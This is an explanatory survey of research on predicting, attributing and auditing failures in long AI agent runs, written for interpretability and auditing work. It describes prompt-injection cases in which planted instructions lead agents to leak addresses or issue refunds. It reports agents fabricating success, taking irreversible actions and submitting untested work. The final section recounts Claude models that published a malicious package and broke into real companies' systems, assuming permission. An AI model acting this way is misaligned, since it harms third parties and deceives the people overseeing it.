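These results cover open-weight models on research tasks, and they test a confidence score, though the full text of the reasoning may contain more information. Other studies have found some early signs of the outcome. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models doing shopping and crafting tasks of up to 20 rounds. In most cases these classifiers could predict failure from the first round, when features such as the number of words written and error messages received were barely better than chance.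 The researchers didn't test what a reader could learn from the reasoning itself.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that when an agent's tools return unreliable information, the observable features available after the first tool call can be enough for a classifier to predict many later failures. These features include how many words the question shares with the search query and the result.

Like a success rate, these early signs concern only the result of a run, not its course.

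### Why good reasoning at step 5 may not describe step 50

Suppose a programming agent writes at step 5, "The bug is probably in the date parser, so I'll fix that and run the tests." This may faithfully explain why it opens the parser's file, but it depends on what the agent knows at step 5. At step 12, a test shows that the parser works correctly, and by step 50 the agent is editing a configuration file.

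Even if each step has a 2% chance of producing a result that changes the plan, the plan at step 5 has only a 40% chance of still being unchanged at step 50. The agent can't mention these results in advance because it hasn't seen them yet. Its own mistakes also become part of the text it reads, as in the running-sum experiments.

The plan may also lose influence without any new evidence against it. It takes a few lines in a history that fills with file contents and error messages, and a program that shortens the history to save space may remove it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard repair plan every five steps, all four models solved more problems, although only one followed the plan more closely.

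*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an agent that plays games of 200 to 400 actions and keeps its commitments in a separate store. By the paper's measure, the agent never abandoned its plan when it had the store, but did so at essentially every opportunity without it. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the comparison used a single game and the measure could be calculated for only two of the three runs without the store.

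An agent's understanding of its goal can change too. In a case from *The Why Behind the Action*, a family's financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal and discourage expensive purchases. The user later reported that an expensive gaming laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. When the user asked about a $1,000 office chair, the assistant recommended it. An explanation from the start of the conversation could have accurately described the assistant as frugal and still led the user to expect advice against the chair.

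*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) models step-by-step reasoning as a "greedy" policy, which chooses whatever looks best at the current step. Such an agent can give a sensible reason for each action without a plan for the whole run. In the maze with the locked door, it might have a good reason for every move towards the exit and never fetch the key. Its reasoning at step 5 can't reveal what it intends to do at step 50 if it has no such intention.

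### Reading the reasoning across a whole run

Written reasoning can still be useful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can help with monitoring even if it doesn't record everything that influenced a decision. The paper proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, and its experiments suggest that this scratchpad may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

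A reader of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* commented that the study found unfaithful reasoning where the model needed very little hidden reasoning, such as when it used an obvious hint. When a problem requires many steps that build on each other, the model may have to write them down to solve it. If so, the written reasoning should be most informative about the difficult parts of a run, and less so about the many small choices in between.

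Someone who follows the reasoning throughout a run can also update a forecast when the agent changes course. In the online research tasks, Li and colleagues detected switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 runs labelled by humans, this search found 76% of the switches and almost never raised a false alarm. An early forecast would have missed these switches, but a reader could see them in the text as they happened. The reader still can't know whether the agent will switch again.

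Chaduvula and colleagues call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient". Because the traces are the agent's own reports, the researchers recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed, the tool's output and the resulting change of state. In their tests, failures to track the state were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Someone reading the reasoning at any one step could miss such a failure, because each step may look consistent with what the agent believes at that point.

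*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that the mistakes that start a failure in long runs are mostly errors of reasoning and planning, which is another reason to read the reasoning an agent writes. But it also finds that some agents fabricate success, and that some runs scored as solved include destructive actions that can't be undone. Someone who had only the agent's own account of such a run could easily believe it had gone well.

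## Can a failed or harmful run be traced to the step that caused it?

After a run goes wrong, a developer usually has a log and needs to find which step to fix. The cause often comes before the last step. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the damage happens when it sends the email, but the cause may be a sentence in a document it opened ten steps earlier.

*Trajectory attribution* ranks the earlier parts of a run by how much they contributed to a later action, which may be harmful, useful or a refusal. It looks for causes within the run, not in the agent's training data. *Failure localisation* tries to find the step that caused a run to fail, and sometimes the agent responsible if several worked together.

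### Ranking the earlier parts of a run

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Huawei, divides a run into components c_1, c_2 and so on. A component can be a user's message, a piece of the agent's reasoning, a stored memory, or a tool call together with its result. To explain an action c_t, an attribution method scores every earlier component as a candidate cause.

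They test two simple methods, both based on the probability that a language model gives to the target action. The incremental method, which follows *The Why Behind the Action*, reveals the run one component at a time and measures how much each addition raises the log probability of the target:

incremental score of c_i = log p(c_t | c_1, …, c_i) − log p(c_t | c_1, …, c_(i−1)).

The removal method, also called leave-one-out, starts with everything before the target and measures how much the log probability falls when one component is missing:

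removal score of c_i = log p(c_t | c_1, …, c_(t−1)) − log p(c_t | the same components without c_i).

Chen and colleagues also divide the removal score by the length of the target text, which doesn't change the ranking within a run.

Suppose an email assistant produces a run with four components:

1. The user asks for a summary of the latest email.
2. The agent opens the email, which contains a planted instruction to send the user's home address to a stranger.
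3. The agent writes that it will now send the address.
4. The agent sends the address.

Component 4 is the target. The table uses made-up probabilities and natural logarithms. The target's probability is 0.8 when all three earlier components are present.

| Component | Probability before and after adding it | Incremental score | Probability without it | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 0.0005, 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
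| 2. Email | 0.001, 0.2 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3. Stated intention | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The incremental method ranks the email first. The removal method ranks the stated intention first, because once the agent has written down what it will do, the model can predict the action fairly well without the email.

Both methods give component 3 the same score. This always happens with the component directly before the target, because removing it leaves the history that existed before it was added. The methods can differ only on earlier components. Removal gives an early component little credit if a later one repeats its content, while the incremental method gives little credit to a component that matters only in combination with something later. For example, a stored memory might say that all reports go to a certain address. The probability of sending a report there may jump only when the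 user asks for one, although the memory determines where the report goes.

### How often the two methods find the labelled cause

The Huawei benchmark contains 1,351 runs from tests of tool-using agents, many of which involve planted instructions or other attacks. Each run has one labelled main cause. Chen and colleagues scored both methods on 1,349 of the runs. The incremental method ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of them, and the removal method did so in 53.7%. The results depended heavily on how far the cause was from the action:

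| Behaviour to explain | Position of the labelled cause | Runs | Incremental | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action that serves the user's task | Directly before | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Action that serves the user's task | Further back | 292 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | Directly before | 189 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Unsafe action | Further back | 342 | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | Directly before | 205 | 18.0% | 94.6% |
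| Refusal for safety reasons | Further back | 204 | 12.7% | 44.6% |

The perfect scores mean little, because those runs typically had only two candidates. Always choosing the component directly before the action would be right in 511 of the 1,349 runs (37.9%), slightly better than the incremental method. The removal method is clearly more accurate than this rule, but it beats the incremental method only when the cause is directly before the action. The table implies that when the cause is further back, removal finds it in about 30% of runs and the incremental method in about 32%.

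For some of the unsafe actions, the labels also include an *attack chain*, the steps through which a malicious influence spread, and an *execution chain*, the steps that carried out the harm. In one run, a series of messages built up a pretext before the user made a request that led the agent to access credentials. Across the three sources of runs, the removal method's top three components included 64% to 90% of the execution chain on average, but only 21% to 29% of the attack chain. A developer who relied on this method would usually see how the agent did the harm, but miss much of what led up to it.

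These percentages measure agreement with labels that language models helped to write. A model proposed each label, a program checked its format, and a model-based reviewer checked its meaning. Chen and colleagues say that people verified the labels, but don't report how often those people disagreed with the labels. They also acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. The labelling procedure didn't include removing the supposed cause and rerunning the agent.

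*The Why Behind the Action* reports much higher accuracy, but for an easier task and on only eight constructed runs. After the incremental method picks an influential component, a second stage scores each sentence in it. The score adds two quantities: how much the log probability of the action falls without the sentence, and how close the sentence alone comes to the log probability given the full history. In 94% of cases, the highest-scoring sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked. This figure covers only the choice of a sentence within a component already selected. The paper offers case studies for the choice of component.

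The case studies show why it's useful to explain actions that don't count as failures. In one, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent immediately issues a refund. The customer is pleased, so the log shows no error. The attribution method traces the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. In another, an assistant reads an email and leaks the user's address, and the method correctly identifies the planted instruction. A developer would still have to test whether the agent obeys similar instructions elsewhere, because the score applies only to this action after this history.

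### Finding the step that made a run fail

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. Their best method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Showing GPT-4o the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while going through the log step by step usually worked best for finding the step. On the shorter logs, GPT-4o found the exact step 12.5% of the time when shown the whole log, compared with 19.1% for random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method was close to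 zero.

The same methods were more useful for finding patterns across runs. For the one hand-built system in the collection, all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. This can help a developer decide what to improve, even though the methods probably identify the wrong step in any one run.

Newer results are better. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (*AgentRx*, 2026) labelled 170 failed runs and built a system that helps a language model diagnose them. The system draws up conditions it can check, based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policies and the run itself. For example, if an agent says that 11 T-shirt options are available, the system recounts them from the search result. It records every violation with its evidence, and a language model uses this record to choose the decisive step. The table shows the results with GPT-5, using the best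 version of the system for each group.

| Source of runs | Median steps | Exact step, GPT-5 alone | Exact step, with AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| General web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Much of the variation reflects the length of the runs. With three steps to choose from, a random guess would be right about a third of the time. The runs on web and file tasks come from the hand-built system in Who&When. GPT-4o's best accuracy there was 12.3%, achieved by combining two methods. GPT-5's 32.6% suggests that stronger models are better at tracing failures, but Barke and colleagues relabelled the runs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

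Violations can also point to the wrong step. In one run, the real error was the agent's false belief that it had downloaded a PDF. The tool instead identified the cause as a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, long after the run had gone wrong.

Tracing a failure also depends on what the log records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. With the full record, a language model that could search the log found the exact step in 30.3% of cases and the responsible agent in 65.9%. When the researchers withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy on the step fell to 17%. They also found that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which contains only outputs, lack enough information for a reliable verdict.

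### Does a failure have one decisive step?

All these accuracies assume a correct answer about what caused the failure, but researchers define it differently. Who&When defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and counts the earliest if there are several. The definition also allows later actions to be corrected too. Taken literally, this favours the first mistake in a run, even if the agents recovered from it and later failed for another reason.

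Barke and colleagues found a run in Who&When with an early error labeled as the cause of the failure, even though the agent in charge had recovered by handing the work to a different agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the agent in charge invented a file path. Barke and colleagues therefore look for the earliest error from which the agents never recover.

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues add the agents' responsibilities to the definition. Suppose one agent gives a wrong travel date at step 4, a second agent whose job is to check dates misses the error at step 6, and a third buys a non-refundable ticket at step 9. Under the definition in Who&When, step 4 caused the failure, because correcting the date would have prevented it. Under the definition in TraceElephant, step 6 caused it, because the system could still recover until the checker failed to do its job. A developer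 could prevent the failure by improving either of the first two agents, or by requiring confirmation before step 9.

Runs with several mistakes are common. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in the 44 runs on web and file tasks, an average of nearly seven per run. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro, a later and much larger benchmark, have more than one acceptable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a "multi-perspective" benchmark instead.

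Other runs fail without a wrong action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) discusses failures of omission, such as an agent never making a required change to a customer's record. In these cases, the label defaults to the point where the agent gave up, which shows when the run stopped but not why.

Agreement between annotators doesn't settle the dispute, because people can apply a definition consistently even when a failure has no single cause. In TraceElephant, first-round agreement on which step caused the failure was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

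### Benchmarks with planted errors

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the failure deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro starts with successful runs, inserts an error at a known step, and keeps the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the inserted error changed the outcome.

However, a method can find inserted errors by their wording, without tracing how the run went wrong. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three models on 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent plays a text game. GPT-4.1 found the inserted error in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A word-counting classifier that processed each step in isolation found it in all 311. In one run, the error was the agent's claim that a book was ready to be placed, although an earlier step showed that the agent hadn't found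 the book. The classifier couldn't have used the earlier step, so it must have relied on the wording of the claim.

An even simpler clue was that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in all but one of these runs, because of how the runs were resumed. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with ordinary reasoning, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9. A company that picked the highest-scoring model on the benchmark would therefore have chosen one that had mostly learned to detect where the reasoning stops.

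The AFTraj benchmark contains both inserted errors and natural ones, which agents made themselves. A similar word-based classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Both had an overall accuracy of 50.3%, but only because the test set had about twice as many inserted errors as natural ones. The kinds of task also differed between the two groups of errors, which may explain part of the gap, but success in finding inserted errors is weak evidence of success in finding natural ones.

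### Running the agent again with one step changed

Most of the definitions above depend on what would have happened if a step had been different, yet the labels usually come from people or models who only read the log. *Counterfactual replay* tests the question directly. The method in Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, works as follows:

1. Record the run, including everything the agent had in front of it at each step.
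2. Choose a step, keep all the earlier actions, and have the same agent make that decision again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and score the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times, because the agent chooses partly at random, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original result.

An experimenter can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from that step on.

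In Shah's example, a message to a customer-service agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the refund goes ahead in 30% of the reruns that start by repeating the lookup, in 35% of those that start with the decision, and in all of those that start later. The lookup was harmless, but repeating it seems to make the most difference because each of those reruns also repeats the decision.

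Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome, and calls it the *point of commitment*. Here that step is the decision to give the refund. It takes many reruns to find this point reliably. If 7 out of 20 reruns end in a refund, the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 57%.

This rule doesn't work when two steps cause a failure jointly. Suppose a payment goes wrong only if the agent misreads the amount and later skips a check, and that each mistake has a 30% chance of happening again when the agent repeats the step. If both mistakes stay in place, failure is certain. Repeating one of the steps lowers the chance of failure to 0.3, a drop of 0.7. Repeating both lowers it to 0.09, a drop of 0.91. The separate drops add up to 1.4, which is more than the total effect. Shapley values divide the total by averaging over the order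 in which the steps are fixed in place:

½[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455 for each step.

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 in an artificial test with a total effect of 0.91. All its tests used artificial models with known causes, so they show that the calculation works but not how well it diagnoses real agents.

Having the agent choose again also can't reveal a mistake it always makes. The delivery robot that waits only for flashing lights will drive into the unlit box in every rerun, so the method finds no effect at that step. *CausalFlow* (2026) avoids this by asking a language model for several corrected versions of a step and continuing the run from each. It counts the step as responsible if any correction leads to success. The more corrections it tries, the more steps it is likely to count as responsible. A clever correction at step 9 might also rescue a run that went wrong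 at step 4.

In TraceElephant, letting a language model test its guesses by rerunning the system raised its accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure only from 30.3% to 33.3%. This may understate the benefit of rerunning, because the labels came from people's judgement of the logs. If a rerun had shown that a label was wrong, the benchmark would have counted the correct answer as an error.

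### What a replay has to restore

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should blame a failure on something in an agent's history without evidence from this kind of experiment. They also warn that if the error changed the environment as well, a rerun that corrects only the text shows the effect of what the agent read, not the full effect of the error.

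Some experiments have separated the effects of the text from those of the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, a benchmark in which programming agents repair a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code was reset to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they continued from the code left by earlier repairs. In another experiment they cite, researchers kept the wording of a false claim the same but changed its apparent source. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim openly when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared as their own thought. This may help explain why an agent's mistakes persist once they are in its history.

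A replay can also differ from the original run even if no one changes a step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They continued the run from each state using a fixed rule instead of a language model, so that any difference had to come from the restoration. Restored copies of the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

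The final scores were the same in every case, so a developer who compared only outcomes wouldn't have noticed the problem. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed came with a figure for how often an unchanged replay matches the original run. Measuring this is a basic check for anyone who wants to use replay in an audit.

### Patterns across many runs

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula et al.) examines which kinds of error are associated with failure, rather than identifying the decisive step in each run. An agent based on o4-mini attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 then read each log, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six requirements the agent had violated, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping track of the current state.

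Failures to track the state stood out because GPT-5 marked them in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this violation and 73.5% of the runs without it.

The paper's comparison between these readings of the logs and SHAP is indirect. Chaduvula and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicts success from GPT-5's six marks, then used SHAP to explain that model, not the agent or anything the agent read. Each run had already been reduced to six yes-or-no answers, so SHAP could not have found the step where a run went wrong. Its ranking is a reasonable summary of the marks, with understanding the user's intent first (0.47), just ahead of tracking the state (0.42) and using tools correctly (0.41).

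The paper also doesn't report checking GPT-5's marks against human labels. On its own, GPT-5 found the decisive step in only about 30% of the retail runs in AgentRx. Recognising a type of violation is probably easier than finding the exact step, but GPT-5's accuracy at recognising violations is unknown.

The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent. The percentages for state tracking correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the table of results lists 22 failures and 28 successes. Three runs therefore seem to have changed category between the two analyses, which could noticeably change the percentages with only 50 runs in total. Even if the counts of 10 and 6 are right, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence because the researchers examined six requirements and highlighted the one with the largest difference.

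These associations also don't show what caused the failures. Long or difficult tasks could make an agent both lose track of the state and fail for other reasons. For another requirement, correct tool use, agents succeeded in 70% of the runs where GPT-5 marked an error and in 56.7% of the others, but this doesn't mean that using tools incorrectly helps. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these marks often reflect minor errors in more ambitious attempts, and they acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational.

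Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in a collection of attacks on agents. In 84.6% of the tasks, the attack reached the agent through a response from an online service. Such responses also accounted for 84.9% of the successful attacks, but that figure mostly reflects how the collection was built rather than any special danger in the responses. After adjusting for the type of attack, the researchers found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

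For the airline agent, a more direct test would be to restore a failed run to the point where the agent lost track of the state, then continue it several times with its record of the booking corrected and several times without the correction. If the agent usually succeeded with the correction and usually failed without it, losing track of the state would be a cause of that failure.

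## What would an audit of whole runs require?

Tracing a failure starts from a run that has already gone wrong. But an auditor has to judge how an agent will behave in future runs, some of which may go wrong in ways that no recorded run has.

### What an auditor needs

Before a hospital uses the delivery robot, an auditor needs runs in which the robot itself drives, with the software the hospital will use and in corridors like the hospital's. Explanations of the robot's decisions would not reliably cover the states it reaches through its own mistakes, and neither would recordings of a surrogate that copies it well.

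Most of these runs will be uneventful, so the auditor also has to stage situations that are rare or in which a mistake would do great harm, such as the unlit box and the open stairwell.

The record of each run has to include everything the agent received as well as everything it did. For a language-model agent, this means the full text the model read at each step, the results of its tools, the state of the environment, and the exact versions of the model and the program around it. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an explanation with evidence of this kind and with checks, such as whether a replay gives the same result.

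If every trolley carries a light, even a complete record can't show whether the robot waits because of obstacles or because of lights. The auditor also needs to be able to restore a moment from the run, switch off the light, and replay the run from there. The replay method has to reproduce the original run when nothing is changed.

People can make sense of almost any run once they have seen it, so the auditor should write down forecasts before the agent produces new runs and score them afterwards. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the robot enters the left lane in 20% of runs, someone who knows only this and always forecasts 20% scores 0.16. An auditor who has studied the robot's explanations and is certain about every run, but wrong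 about a quarter of them, scores 0.25, which is worse than if they had ignored the explanations and used the past frequency.

### How many runs are enough?

If an agent fails in a share p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who sees n clean runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

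p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 test runs of language-model agents that cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The table uses that average to give a rough idea of the price.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in 100,000 uses | Cost of the test |
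|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 | $55 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 | $550 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $5,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | $55,000 |

Three hundred runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 1%. One failure among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%.

A fault that is very rare per step can be common per run. If it occurs once in 10,000 steps, it affects 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%, of runs with 500 steps. An auditor who studied accurate explanations of 1,000 randomly chosen steps would have a 90% chance of never seeing it. Sixty whole runs would have a 95% chance of containing it. Those runs contain 30 times as many steps, but a program can often check how a run turned out without anyone reading every step.

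The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the runs in actual use. Three hundred attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks, and an ordinary sample may not include the dangerous situation. If an unlit box appears in one in a thousand of the robot's runs and the robot always hits it, 300 ordinary runs have a 74% chance of containing no collision. One run with a staged box would expose the problem.

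The staged run doesn't show how often boxes appear, so the auditor also needs logs from ordinary use. The overall failure rate from this cause is the frequency of the situation multiplied by the failure rate within it, which here is 0.001 × 1, or 0.1%. If the hospital starts leaving more boxes in its corridors, it can update the frequency and recalculate without new tests.

### Running and recording the tests

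A *harness* is a program that gives agents the same tasks, runs each attempt in its own environment and records what happens. Kapoor and colleagues built one that logs every model call, along with tool calls, settings and costs. They used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

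Some differences between runs appeared in the logs but not in the scores. A web agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card details along the way. In an airline customer-service test, an agent whose user had a budget of $1,000 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that the agent's prompt for this test contained examples from the test itself, but only after they had spent $1,000 on runs they then had to discard.

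They ran most combinations of agent and task set only once, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. Their results therefore don't show how much an agent's behaviour varies between attempts at the same task. They also found that the systems could change without notice. One provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day the newer version was released, and kept the same name. An audit from the day before would have described an agent that customers could no longer use through that provider.

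Kapoor and colleagues could see in the logs where agents went wrong, but they couldn't afford to replay the runs, so they couldn't tell whether correcting an error would have rescued a run or merely led to the next error. Replaying every step of a 500-step run 20 times takes 10,000 continuations, which is about as much work as 5,000 full runs. Even at $1.84 a run, examining one run this way would cost $9,200, so an auditor has to choose a few steps to replay.

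### Reading the transcripts

According to Transluce, a research organisation, the transcript of a single agent run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Transluce's tool Docent uses language models to read these transcripts. The user describes a behaviour such as "cheating", then uses Transluce's tools to refine the description into a detailed procedure that a language model can apply to every run. Docent can also combine these readings with ordinary database queries, for example to select only failed runs before reading them.

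Kapoor and colleagues applied Docent to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In 40% to 56% of failed tasks, the agent had encountered an obstacle outside its control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. An auditor who counted only failures would have blamed the agent for many problems that its users might never have.

They then checked samples of the flagged runs by hand. The flags were right in 87% of 49 cases on one benchmark, 94% of 36 on another and all 31 on a third. They didn't measure how many cases Docent had missed, which is harder because someone has to read long transcripts that contain nothing of interest. But the missed cases matter most for an audit. If a language model flags 50 runs out of 10,000, and people read 300 of the others without finding the behaviour, up to about 1% of the unflagged runs could still contain it, which is about 100 runs, or twice as many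 as the model flagged.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines advice from government AI institutes, METR and universities. In its worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Reading a few transcripts showed that some models had refused to carry out key steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others worded differently, so Dubois and colleagues had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to total refusal.

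Such judges fail in several ways. In this example, the judge sometimes continued the cybersecurity exercise instead of grading it. Others refuse to assess a transcript or report content that isn't there, and they often do poorly on long texts. Some give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from models similar to themselves. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the judge cite the lines it relies on and comparing its verdicts with human labels, including for runs it did not flag. They recommend repeating this comparison whenever the judge's own model changes. They also suggest reading some transcripts in full and closely checking runs that hit a limit or succeeded suspiciously fast.

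Auditors also need consistent terms for what they find, or they can't compare audits. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a vocabulary called Act-ONOMY, built from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning, retrieving and evaluating, divided into 46 narrower ones and 120 specific behaviours. Two researchers who independently labelled 20 new descriptions agreed well on the broad actions (0.87 out of 1, after correcting for chance) and somewhat less on the narrower ones (0.72).

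Gao and colleagues had a language model apply these labels to two runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software. In the run that solved its problem, the agent took 10 turns to find the bug, patch it, check the fix and submit. In the failed run, it took 16 turns and reached two dead ends before it found the right file. About a quarter of the labels in each run marked actions that carried something out, but the share marking reasoning was 27% in the successful run and 42% in the failed one.

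The labels also revealed a sequence near the end of the failed run. The agent wrote that it ought to test its change, noted that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted anyway. Totals for each type of action wouldn't show this sequence, since they don't record order.

To see whether the pattern recurred, Gao and colleagues labelled 32 runs and found it in 4 of the 16 that failed and 1 of the 16 that succeeded. The difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.33). Even if it is real, using the pattern as a warning sign would have missed three quarters of the failures. Looking for it in a larger sample was still the right next step, because a pattern noticed in one run is only a hypothesis about the others.

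### Four break-ins during tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

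Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 runs. These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 300 would have had a 99% chance of missing them all. The failures weren't all independent, since in four of the six runs the model was attempting the same exercise and attacked the same company.

The July search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident was found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring but not a strong test, because a search that misses a quarter of incidents would still find all four about a third of the time.

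In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded from such statements that its models believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

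Its researchers took each tool result that the model had received during the run, showed it without the preceding history to a fresh copy of the same model, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged only about 1% that way. A tester who showed the model one result at a time would have concluded that it usually recognises a real system, and would have been badly wrong about how it treated the same results during a long task.

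The model's answers also depended on when the researchers asked. They cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might about 88% of the time. This rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

Replays with edited evidence showed that the model's stated doubts had little effect on its actions. When the researchers added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as often as before. Only a direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22%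 of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The effect of a reminder to stay within the exercise soon wore off. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An explanation of the model's immediate response to the reminder would have been accurate at that point but misleading a few steps later.

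In another incident, an internal research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The recorded run was an unusually good outcome, but nobody could have known that from the transcript alone, and a reader might reasonably have concluded that the model backs off once it knows a target is real.

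Claude Opus 4.7 caused a similar incident for a different reason. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the target 69% of the time, and 67% when a record was added showing that the company had existed for years. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those actions were harmless reading of pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Someone who knew only about the Mythos 5 incident would probably have tried to fix the wrong problem.

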